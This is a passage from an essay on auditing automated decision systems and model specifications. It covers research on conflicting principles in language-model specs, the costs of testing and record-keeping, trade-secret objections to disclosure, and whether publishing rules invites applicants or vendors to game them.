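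The wording of a model specification can also leave room for unstated criteria. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models requests in which two legitimate principles conflicted, and found more than 70,000 cases where the models' answers diverged significantly. When a specification requires a model to be both kind and frank but doesn't settle which matters more, something else has to determine the answer, such as the raters' preferences or the balance of rewards. Anthropic's constitution relies heavily on explaining reasons instead of listing rules. That may help a model in unforeseen situations, but it gives an auditor fewer exact statements to test.

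### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Records and tests cost money, and lawmakers cited the burden of compliance as one reason for postponing the European duties. The amended Act also lets smaller companies use a simplified documentation form. Citron argues, however, that testing and record-keeping are mostly fixed costs, while an undetected wrong rule does more damage with every case. American courts can overlook this when they weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit. Suppose an expert charges $100,000 to examine a benefits program, and one child's lost coverage is worth $5,000. The examination looks wasteful if the court considers only that child, but if the same faulty rule cut off 2,000 children, the examination would protect $10 million worth of coverage. Errors can also cost the state money. In 2008, Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million for mistakes in processing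 food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

Companies also object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. This is a reasonable objection to publishing a whole model, but a weak one to publishing most change records. A competitor gains nothing from learning that a bank refuses incomplete forms. Courts sometimes compromise by letting experts examine code in confidence. In the DNA case, though, the experts worked under a protective order, so other defendants couldn't learn about the deleted data until a judge unsealed the findings.

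The last objection is that people will game any rule they can read. How serious this is depends on the rule. If the bank publishes its limit on debt, applicants can satisfy it by paying off debts, which is what the bank wants. If it announces that it refuses forms without a landline number, some applicants will invent one. A criterion that people can satisfy so easily was probably a poor measure already. The objection is harder to answer for security screening, and Citron accepts that the American "No Fly" list might stay exempt from open code.

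Citron warns that a vendor who knew the test cases could add hidden code to pass them, and suggests changing the cases constantly and perhaps keeping their details confidential. An agency can do both and still publish every rule the system is supposed to follow.
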